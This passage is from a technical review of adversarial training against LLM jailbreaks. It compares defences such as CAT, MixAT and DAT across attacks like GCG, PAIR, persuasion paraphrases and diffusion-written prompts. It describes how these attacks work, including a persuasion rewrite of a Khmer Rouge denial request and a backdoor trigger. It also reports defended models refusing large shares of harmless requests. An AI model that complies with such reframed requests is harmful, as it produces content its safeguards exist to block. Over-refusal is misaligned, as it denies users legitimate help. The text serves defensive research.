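| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 43.2 → 43.0 |

GCG succeeded much less often on every model, although none had been trained on suffixes. Protection against PAIR was inconsistent. After CAT, PAIR succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-mini and nearly as often on Mistral, so a developer can infer little about robustness to paraphrases from robustness to suffixes.

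CAPO's robustness gains came from the perturbations. Training with its loss but without any attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request, on both Gemma and Phi-3-mini. A single gradient step worked about as well as ten. It cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, though it lowered the MMLU score slightly more than ten steps did. A team short of compute could therefore start with one step.

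Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy that takes less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the proxy needs more testing.

### Moving the perturbation to hidden layers

A language model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token. Latent adversarial training perturbs these lists, either instead of the embeddings or as well as them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reason that these lists represent more abstract concepts than the embeddings do, so perturbing them should reach the causes of harmful behaviour more directly.

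The model computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$, where $f_\theta$ represents the layers below the perturbation $\delta$ and $g_\theta$ those above it. PGD searches for a $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. Training then teaches the model, with $\delta$ still applied, to give the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers and limited the size of the perturbation separately at each one. They perturbed only the token positions of the request, because the attack and the training use different answers.

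They used the $-\log(1-p)$ version of the away term, which had failed for Xhonneux and colleagues. For Llama 3, their usefulness term penalised any change in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of training it on the answers in the dataset. This version generally worked better, perhaps because those answers are worse than the ones a capable model would already give.

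The table shows results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. Refusal training uses the same loss with no perturbation, and the method in the last column adds perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden layers. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
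| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG after many harmful examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone brought most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, which makes it an essential baseline for any adversarial method. It reduced robustness to PAIR, but adding the perturbations more than reversed that loss. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show what the hidden layers contributed. A separate experiment on Llama 2 also tested embedding perturbations alone, and the combination was the most robust on average.

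These rates depend heavily on the judge. On the original Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate was 19.7% with the judge used for the table and 59.6% with the *HarmBench* classifier. The methods ranked similarly with both judges, but success rates from papers that use different judges are not comparable.

Training with perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, but only about 36 times as many measured processor-hours as the perturbation method. The perturbation method has more settings to tune than CAT, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all mattered. Paraphrases remained a weak point. The researchers manually got the trained Llama 3 to answer a harmful request by presenting it as curiosity after a history lesson.

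Hidden-layer perturbations also helped against backdoors, where someone has trained a model to behave harmfully whenever a secret string appears in the prompt. A defender who doesn't know the string can't put it in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five such models to prefer harmless answers, with and without perturbations. For the model triggered by "SpyL4bb", a reward model scored answers to triggered prompts at $-6.95$ before training, $-1.27$ after ordinary preference training and $2.78$ after training with perturbations, where higher is safer. The perturbations elicited the harmful behaviour without the trigger, so training could remove it.

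### Why embedding perturbations might protect against tokens

Fu and Wang's 2026 theory offers an explanation for CAT's success against suffixes. The theory concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt. In its setup, each prompt gives a linear transformer $N$ solved regression problems, and the transformer has to predict the answer to one more.

The attacker may change the inputs of the last $M$ solved problems, each by at most $\rho$, which stands in for a suffix. Training instead perturbs the embeddings of all $N$ problems, each by at most $\varepsilon$. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under attack is at most

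$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in each of $d$ directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A longer or stronger attack raises the limit.

A larger training radius lowers the limit by an amount that depends on $\sigma_{\min}$. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, a radius of 1 halves the fraction, but a radius of 0.05 adds only 0.000006 to the denominator. The theorem therefore gives little information about small radii unless the embedding matrix has very small singular values. The stand-in for a suffix also alters existing examples instead of adding new tokens as a real suffix does. The result makes it plausible that protection transfers from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't predict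 how much a particular chat model will gain.

The formula also suggests an improvement. A few large singular values raise the numerator, and one very small value lowers the denominator, so the values should be similar. Take two singular values of 2 and 1, a radius of 1 and a negligible attack. The fraction is then $17/2=8.5$. If both values are 1.5, it is $10.1/6.1$, or about 1.7. Fu and Wang add a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss and call the result ER-CAT:

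$$L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. Training a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model took 13 to 17 minutes with CAT and one to three and a half minutes longer with ER-CAT.

The table shows CAT before the arrow and ER-CAT after it. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often a judging model preferred the chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are in per cent.

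| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate | Win rate before any training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 36.7 → 65.1 | 76.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 15.8 → 29.1 | 91.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 67.5 → 65.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 45.7 → 29.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 77.1 → 74.1 | 91.1 |
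| Gemma-2B | 41.8 without defence; 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 41.8 → 40.4 | 64.0 |

ER-CAT's results are mixed, although Fu and Wang conclude that it offers a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Llama-2 became clearly harder to attack with little loss of usefulness, while Vicuna and Mistral became more useful but somewhat easier to attack. On Llama-3.1, ER-CAT slightly improved resistance to both attacks in the table but lowered the win rate by 16 points.

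ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients.

Both methods reduced usefulness here far more than multiple-choice tests would suggest. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% with CAT, whereas its MMLU accuracy fell by less than four points in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiment. The two training runs differed, but a developer should judge usefulness on written answers as well as on multiple-choice questions.

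### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all the attacked requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change only the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $r$ of equal weights. This is equivalent to minimising

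$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

over the model's parameters and over $\lambda\ge 0$. $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, the hard example gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. If it is 1, the hard example gets 71%.

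Zhang and colleagues learn $\lambda$ along with the model in one version and solve for its best value at every step in the other. WARDEN leaves the attack and the usefulness term unchanged, so it can be added to any method that computes a loss for each example.

The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, followed by the share of harmless requests answered, both as percentages. The attacks were plain harmful requests, human-written prompts designed to get past safety training, AutoDAN and GCG.

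| Model | Method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.9 / 100 | 6.3 / 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 / 97.5 | 19.8 / 55 | 12.1 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 / 100 | 5.6 / 95 | 5.8 / 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 / 97.5 | 38.6 / 95 | 20.6 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 / 97.5 | 7.8 / 97.5 | 6.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0.0 / 85 | 0.3 / 97.5 | 0.1 / 97.5 |
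| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |

The best result is CAPO on Mistral, where solving for $\lambda$ more than halved the attack success rate and made the model refuse one more harmless request in 40. On Zephyr, the same combination nearly halved the attack success rate, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues mention over-refusal on Llama-3-8B as the main exception to their results, but compliance with harmless requests fell more on Zephyr.

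WARDEN's gains over CAT are harder to interpret because runs of the same method can differ by as much as most of these gains. CAT's developers released a CAT-trained Llama-3-8B with an average attack success rate of 1.3%, while the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained from public code had a rate of 6.3%.

On Mistral with CAPO, attacks succeeded least often when WARDEN's divergence limit was about 0.1. Higher limits, which allow stronger reweighting, made the model easier to attack, perhaps because a few examples then dominated training. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting, so a trainer who adopts WARDEN should solve for $\lambda$ at each step. They should also check for over-refusal.

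## Comparing and combining the families in chat models

The chat-model results discussed so far come from experiments that used different requests, attacks and judges. *MIXAT* tested methods from all three families on the same model with the same attacks, so their scores are directly comparable.

The researchers took 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked each model in seven ways. They sent the plain request, added GCG suffixes, tried prompts people had written to get past safety training, and ran four attacks that rewrite the request (PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP). In PAP, a language model rewrites the request using persuasion strategies. In one example, the plain request asked for an article presenting the Khmer Rouge's brutality as a Western myth. The PAP version described elderly neighbours with good memories of the regime and asked for a thoughtful article on its complexities.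 Llama3-8B refused the plain request but complied with the PAP version.

The table gives attack success rates (%) for Zephyr-7B. R2D2 trains on suffixes, PAP-AT trains on PAP's paraphrases, and CAT perturbs embeddings. The last three rows combine methods.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
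| R2D2 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Suffix attacks never succeeded against R2D2, but PAP succeeded on 65% of requests. Against PAP-AT, suffix attacks succeeded on 55% of requests and PAP on 2.5%. Against CAT, which the researchers retrained from public code, suffix attacks succeeded on 12.5% and PAP on 25%. Although each model resisted some attacks well, each failed on 67.5% to 77.5% of requests when one successful attack was enough to count as a failure. The order of the three means little, because repeating five of the attacks on the released CAT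 model gave rates of 70%, 40% and 55% on this same measure.

### Two text defences that fail on each other's attack

In PAP-AT, a separate language model writes the paraphrases, using persuasion strategies chosen at random from a set of 40. The researchers don't say whether they generated the paraphrases before or during training, but the timing doesn't affect the texts, because the paraphrasing model gets no feedback from the model being trained and doesn't search for its weaknesses. They could have generated all the paraphrases in advance, so PAP-AT fits under data augmentation, with back-translation, whereas R2D2 is an input-space method.

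Both methods therefore train on altered text, and both GCG and PAP attack with altered text. If sharing a space with the attack were enough, each defence should have coped with both attacks. What protects a model, as the inequality behind the matching argument implies, is training on a set that contains the attacker's changes. For a request $x$, a suffix attack with $k$ tokens searches

$$\{\,x\oplus s : s\in\mathcal{V}^k\,\}$$

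where $\oplus$ joins two texts, and a paraphrase attack searches the set $\mathcal{R}(x)$ of rewordings. Every text in the suffix set begins with the original request, and hardly any rewording does. The two sets barely overlap, so a low worst loss on one implies nothing about the other.

CAT's results support the same conclusion. Although CAT changes no tokens in training, GCG succeeded much less often against it than against PAP-AT. CAT also stopped all the human-written prompts, which succeeded against PAP-AT on 57.5% of requests. Knowing only whether a defence operates on text or on embeddings would not have been enough to predict these results.

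R2D2's apparent partial resistance to rewriting by PAIR and TAP may depend on how closely a request resembles those it trained on. Both attacks had low success rates against R2D2 in this comparison, but on 40 harmful requests from another collection, XSTest, PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time and TAP 62.5%. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because R2D2 started from Mistral's base model instead of Zephyr.

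### Perturbing the embeddings of a paraphrase

MixAT combines data augmentation with embedding-space perturbation. For each batch of harmful requests it does the following:

1. With probability $\alpha$, replace the requests with PAP paraphrases. Otherwise keep the original wording.
2. Look up the embeddings and take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Train the model on the perturbed embeddings with the three-part loss that CAT uses.

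DualAT uses the same ingredients separately. Its paraphrase batches skip step 2, so the model trains on paraphrases as written and on perturbed versions of the original requests, but never on a perturbed paraphrase. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ denotes the embeddings of $x$, the perturbation sets are

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\mathcal{E}(x')+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\{x\},\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

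$$S_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=\{\mathcal{E}(x') : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

MixAT's set contains all of DualAT's, since $\delta$ may be zero. It also contains a ball around every paraphrase, whereas DualAT's set includes only the paraphrase itself.

The researchers varied $\alpha$ on Zephyr. The table gives, in per cent, the at-least-one success rate followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

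| Share of paraphrase batches | MixAT | DualAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0 / 54.4 | 75.0 / 54.4 |
| 10% | 22.5 / 42.4 | 47.5 / 48.8 |
| 30% | 10.0 / 58.8 | 65.0 / 38.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 / 26.0 | 22.5 / 52.8 |
| 70% | 20.0 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 50.4 |
| 90% | 7.5 / 46.4 | 32.5 / 39.2 |
| 100% | 12.5 / 6.4 | 77.5 / 6.0 |

At 0%, both methods are CAT trained for two epochs instead of its usual five. That model failed on 75% of requests, so the shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness.

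At 100%, DualAT becomes PAP-AT, so the columns differ only in the perturbation. Adding the perturbation cut the at-least-one rate from 77.5% to 12.5% with almost no change in refusals. GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 2.5%, although neither model had trained on suffixes. Plain harmful requests still worked 7.5% of the time, and the researchers attribute this kind of failure to training on too few unaltered requests.

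At intermediate ratios, MixAT was more robust than DualAT in eight of nine cases. MixAT's score varied between 5% and 22.5% without a clear trend, while DualAT's ranged from 15% to 72.5%. Someone training with MixAT therefore has little reason to tune $\alpha$ finely.

To explain the advantage, the researchers measured how similar a language model's representations of several versions of the Khmer Rouge request were. The perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original request and, overall, closer to the version with a GCG suffix. This fits the idea that perturbing a paraphrase reaches regions that neither change reaches alone. But this evidence comes from one request, and in another of their examples the perturbation made the model repeat "the" instead of giving a harmful answer. The comparison at 100% is much better evidence that the combination works.

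### Refusals and costs

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. The blunt requests in the table are 40 harmless ones that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the style of HarmBench. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, on a scale of 100. The cost is the estimated price of training one Zephyr-7B model.

| Training | XSTest requests refused (%) | Blunt requests refused (%) | Conversation score | Cost ($) |
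|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 61.4 | – |
| R2D2 | 66.4 | 70.0 | 50.2 | 192.0 |
| CAT | 50.0 | 5.0 | 53.7 | 20.0 |
| PAP-AT | 6.0 | 2.5 | 54.1 | 8.9 |
| DualAT | 52.8 | 15.0 | 54.2 | not reported |
| MixAT | 26.0 | 2.5 | 54.3 | 11.2 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 43.6 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 80.2 |

MixAT refused about half as many XSTest requests as DualAT and was harder to attack. The size of the difference in refusals is uncertain, because three MixAT training runs that differed only in the random seed refused 11.6%, 26% and 37.2% of requests. DualAT refused 52.8%, which is above that range but comes from a single run. All the defended models had lower conversation scores than the original Zephyr, and PAP-AT's score fell as much as the others' even though it refused so few requests.

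MixAT cost less than CAT only because its run was shorter. It made 300 updates in four hours, or one every 48 seconds, while CAT made 760 at about 32 seconds each. PAP-AT took 34 seconds per update even though it uses no gradient attack, probably because paraphrases are longer than plain requests. The paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run. DualAT applies the gradient attack to half its batches by default, so with the same number of updates it should cost between $8.90 and $11.20.

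Adding suffixes makes training much slower. In the last row of the table, 10% of the harmful examples carried a GCG suffix, 45% were paraphrases and 45% were plain requests, all with perturbed embeddings. The suffix search ran for only 100 steps during training, compared with 500 in the test attack, but adding the suffixes still lowered GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%. Training time on the same kind of processor rose from about two hours to 16. *MIXAT* describes the increase as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and the reported times support the higher figure.

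MixAT's at-least-one rate on Zephyr is given as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the main table. Three repetitions of the attacks gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so either reported figure is a fair summary. On a larger set of 240 requests, plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN together broke MixAT on 6.7% and CAT on 56.2%. The researchers left GCG out of that test because it would have taken six days per model on one graphics processor.

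A trainer can still adjust the balance after training. Like CAT, MixAT uses LoRA, so the trainer can scale the change $AB$ to the original parameters $W_0$ by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained one. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the model began to refuse far too often.

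### Zephyr is the favourable case

The researchers also trained five other models. The table gives the at-least-one success rate and then, where available, the share of XSTest requests refused, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 / 0.8 | 95.0 / 31.2 | 100.0 / 14.8 | 52.5 / 44.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 2.0 | 82.5 / 51.6 | 70.0 / 15.6 | 25.0 / 60.0 |
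| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0 / 5.6 | 82.5 / 26.8 | 67.5 / 7.6 | 12.5 / 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 / 0.8 | 92.5 / 47.6 | 85.0 / 28.4 | 15.0 / 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 1.2 | 82.5 / 58.0 | 100.0 / 8.0 | 7.5 / 52.8 |

MixAT was the most robust of the three on every model by a wide margin. On Mistral, though, attacks still succeeded on more than half of the requests, and GCG alone on 40%. MixAT also refused between 41% and 60% of the harmless XSTest requests on these models, more than CAT on four of the five. Part of its robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse more often.

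Sheshadri and colleagues released a Llama3-8B model trained with hidden-layer perturbations. Attacks broke it on 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT, but it refused 36.4% of the XSTest requests, compared with 60% for MixAT. A developer might reasonably prefer it for a general assistant. However, it may be hard to reproduce, because the researchers' own run with the published code gave an at-least-one rate of 67.5%.

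MixAT does worse than CAT against some attacks. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests with MixAT and 7.5% with CAT. An attack that fills the prompt with made-up examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT and never against CAT.

The choice of attacks can even reverse the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues tested the released Llama3-8B models, the average attack success rate was 1.3% for CAT and 3.1% for MixAT. Their four attacks did not include PAP, TAP or PAIR, the three that had been most effective against CAT. When they added WARDEN's reweighting to MixAT, GCG's success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 12.5% to 5%, and the model answered all 40 blunt harmless requests instead of 36. Both changes are improvements, but they amount to only three and four requests.

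### Covering the prompts people might write

An at-least-one rate counts only the attacks that evaluators tried. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from failures that need no elaborate attack. A model may refuse a request with an optimised suffix but comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

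They trace such failures to a source of error that training against stronger perturbations doesn't remove. Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that might naturally lead to a harmful answer, and $R_D$ the same average over the training prompts alone. Let $\hat{R}_D$ be the loss at the perturbations that the training search actually finds. The gap between the loss that matters and the loss that training measures is then

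$$R-\hat{R}_D=\underbrace{(R-R_D)}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_D-\hat{R}_D)}_{\text{search}}$$

Coverage error occurs when the training prompts are a poor sample of what people write, while search error occurs when the gradient steps miss the worst point near a training prompt. CAT addresses search error, but taking more steps around "How do I do this?" may never prepare a model for "How did people do this?", which has different tokens and embeddings.

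The remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), needs a large supply of natural prompts for each harmful answer. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, which is the wrong way round. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text from whatever surrounds it, so it can hold an answer fixed and fill in the prompt that might have come before. DAT uses one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

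1. Take the opening of a harmful answer for each of 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training set.
2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. Run the model to be defended on each prompt, and have a judging model score how harmful its answer is.
4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in all.
5. Train on these prompts with CAT's embedding perturbations, together with ordinary conversations on which the model's predictions should stay the same.

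Steps 1 to 4 are offline data augmentation, and the filter in step 4 targets the original model's weaknesses. The perturbations in step 5 adapt to the model as it changes. Hu and colleagues limit these perturbations by the number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama3-8B, and set no effective limit on their radius. They don't report how much compute the training took. Generating the data alone takes 100,000 prompts, with an answer from the defended model and a judgement for each, but a trainer has to do this only once per model.

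Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the coverage error. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, replacing natural prompts with the diffusion model's prompts changes the average worst-case loss by at most $2M\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Any two losses in that range differ by at most $2M$, so the limit is informative only if the diffusion model imitates natural prompts closely, and nobody has measured how closely LLaDA does. The training also differs from what the proof assumes, because it keeps only the most effective prompts and drops the thresholds that kept CAT's loss from diverging.

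### What each part of DAT contributes

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Hu and colleagues attacked Llama3-8B on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that rely on many attempts. One sends the plain request 1,000 times. Best-of-N sends 1,000 copies of the request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model, much as in DAT's training. The table gives attack success rates (%).

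| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, repeated | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |

At least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests after training with CAT, and on the same share after training on diffusion prompts without perturbations. CAT stopped all the scrambled copies but failed on natural rewordings, which the diffusion prompts largely fixed while giving no protection against scrambling. DAT, which uses both diffusion prompts and perturbations, lowered the share to 36%. It answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, the same as CAT, so it didn't gain its robustness by refusing more.

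The CAT and DAT runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and the weight on ordinary conversations. These differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of 52 points, especially since the gap was even larger for Qwen2.5-14B, from 93% with CAT to 18% with DAT.

Two further experiments suggest that coverage depends on the quality of the prompts as well as their number. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues then replaced the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective, which failed to draw out the harmful answer even from the undefended model. With the two models matched for compliance with harmless requests, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time after training on the weak prompts. That is higher than the 54% after training on a single strong prompt per behaviour.

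### Why the same model scores 15% and 77%

The MixAT row in that table is for the released Llama3-8B model trained with suffixes. At least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests in its developers' tests, compared with 77% in tests by Hu and colleagues.

Inpainting accounts for the whole increase. The other four attacks succeeded on 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of requests, so together they succeeded on at most 10%, which is in line with the earlier 15%. The same holds for Qwen2.5-14B, where inpainting succeeded on 75% of requests and the other four attacks together on at most 7%, close to the 5% the developers had reported. The two studies used different requests and judges, but these differences aren't needed to explain the result.

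Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trains on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG, instead of natural prompts that work on many models. They support this distinction by showing that inpainting prompts found against Llama3-8B transferred to five other models far better than GCG's suffixes did. But their explanation of MixAT's failure is incomplete, because only a tenth of its harmful examples contained a suffix, and 45% were fluent paraphrases written without reference to the model. A likelier weakness is that those paraphrases all use one of 40 persuasion strategies, while a natural prompt can elicit a harmful answer without persuasion.

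The number of attempts also matters. Suppose one prompt in 700 succeeds against a defended model, and successes are independent. Ten prompts, the number of persuasion strategies in the PAP test, would then break about 1.4% of requests, while 1,024 prompts would break 77%. Many attempts don't guarantee success, since best-of-N was allowed 1,000 and broke MixAT on only 2% of requests. But a defence that looks nearly perfect against a few rewordings may be much weaker against an attacker who tries many varied prompts.

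DAT also had an advantage in this test, because the attack that decided the ranking uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training data. The requests were different, so DAT hadn't simply memorised the prompts, but it had trained on prompts in the same style. PAIR, which neither model trained on, succeeded against DAT on 8% of requests and against MixAT on 3%. Hu and colleagues didn't test DAT with PAP, TAP or human-written prompts, so DAT's lead over MixAT may not extend to them.

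MixAT and DAT both collect rewordings of harmful requests and then perturb the embeddings around each one. They differ mainly in where the rewordings come from. A trainer could pool persuasive paraphrases, diffusion prompts, translations and past-tense versions without changing the rest of the procedure. Neither study tried this, but their results suggest that pooling would use limited compute better than taking more gradient steps around the same few prompts.

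## Checking whether the training worked

One released MixAT model failed on 15% of requests in its developers' tests and on 77% in another team's, so a success rate means little without details of the test. A team that has trained its own model should run five checks, in this order:

1. Measure performance on unaltered inputs before and after training. If the model has become much worse at its job, there is no point in paying for attacks.
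2. Run the attack used in training again, from scratch, on the finished model. A high success rate suggests a mistake in the training run, or too little training.
3. Run attacks of other kinds. A model trained on suffixes should face paraphrases and translations, and a classifier trained on synonym swaps should face misspellings.
4. Run attacks adapted to the finished model. Here the attacker knows how the defence works and revises each attempt after seeing the last result.
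5. Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and count how many the model refuses.

The fifth check takes little compute, so a team can run it on every trial version. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that it needs only one answer per request, while a standard GCG attack needs 256,000 forward passes. The check also belongs at the end, because fixing a weakness found in checks 2 to 4 often makes a model refuse more.

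The harmless requests must be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues give the example of asking how to stab a balloon to make it pop, which any model should answer. They contrast this with asking for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, which some developers would want the model to refuse. For a classifier, the equivalent test is a small edit that changes the correct label, such as "hardly" to "just" in the film review described earlier, since a model trained to ignore small edits may ignore that one too.

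Four failures are common:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model resists only the attack it rehearsed | Low success rate for that attack, much higher rates for other kinds |
| Over-refusal | The model answers fewer harmless requests as attack success rates fall |
| The search is too weak to find existing failures | The attack also does badly on the untrained model, or its success rate keeps rising with more steps |
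| The judge model miscounts harmful answers | People who read a sample disagree with the judge, or two judges give very different rates |

R2D2 is an example of the first failure. It trained the model on suffixes that push it towards fixed opening sentences from the dataset. Beyer and colleagues note that the trained model resists other attacks aimed at those sentences, such as AutoDAN, better than it resists PAIR, which relies on them less. An evaluator should therefore vary the attack's target answer and use harmful requests that are not in the training data.

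### Counting broken requests

This invented example shows how separate success rates can mislead. Three attacks each try the same five harmful requests.

| Request | Suffix | Paraphrase | Translation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| B | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |
| C | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| D | Failure | Failure | Success | Success |
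| E | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Each attack succeeds 20% of the time, but someone who can try all three gets harmful answers to 60% of the requests. If all three had succeeded only on request A, the separate rates would be the same, but the at-least-one rate would be 20%. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the separate rates alone, and so has to keep the result for every request.

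More tries per request also raise the attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison for giving one attack 392 tries per request and its rival only one. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers vary a lot. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

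*MIXAT* reports a similar effect. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed the average success rate, but increased the chance that at least one of ten answers would be harmful. Two models are comparable only if the attacker gets the same number of tries against each.

### What 40 requests can show

Suppose an attack succeeds on 6 of 40 requests, a rate of 15%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate on requests of this kind:

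$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

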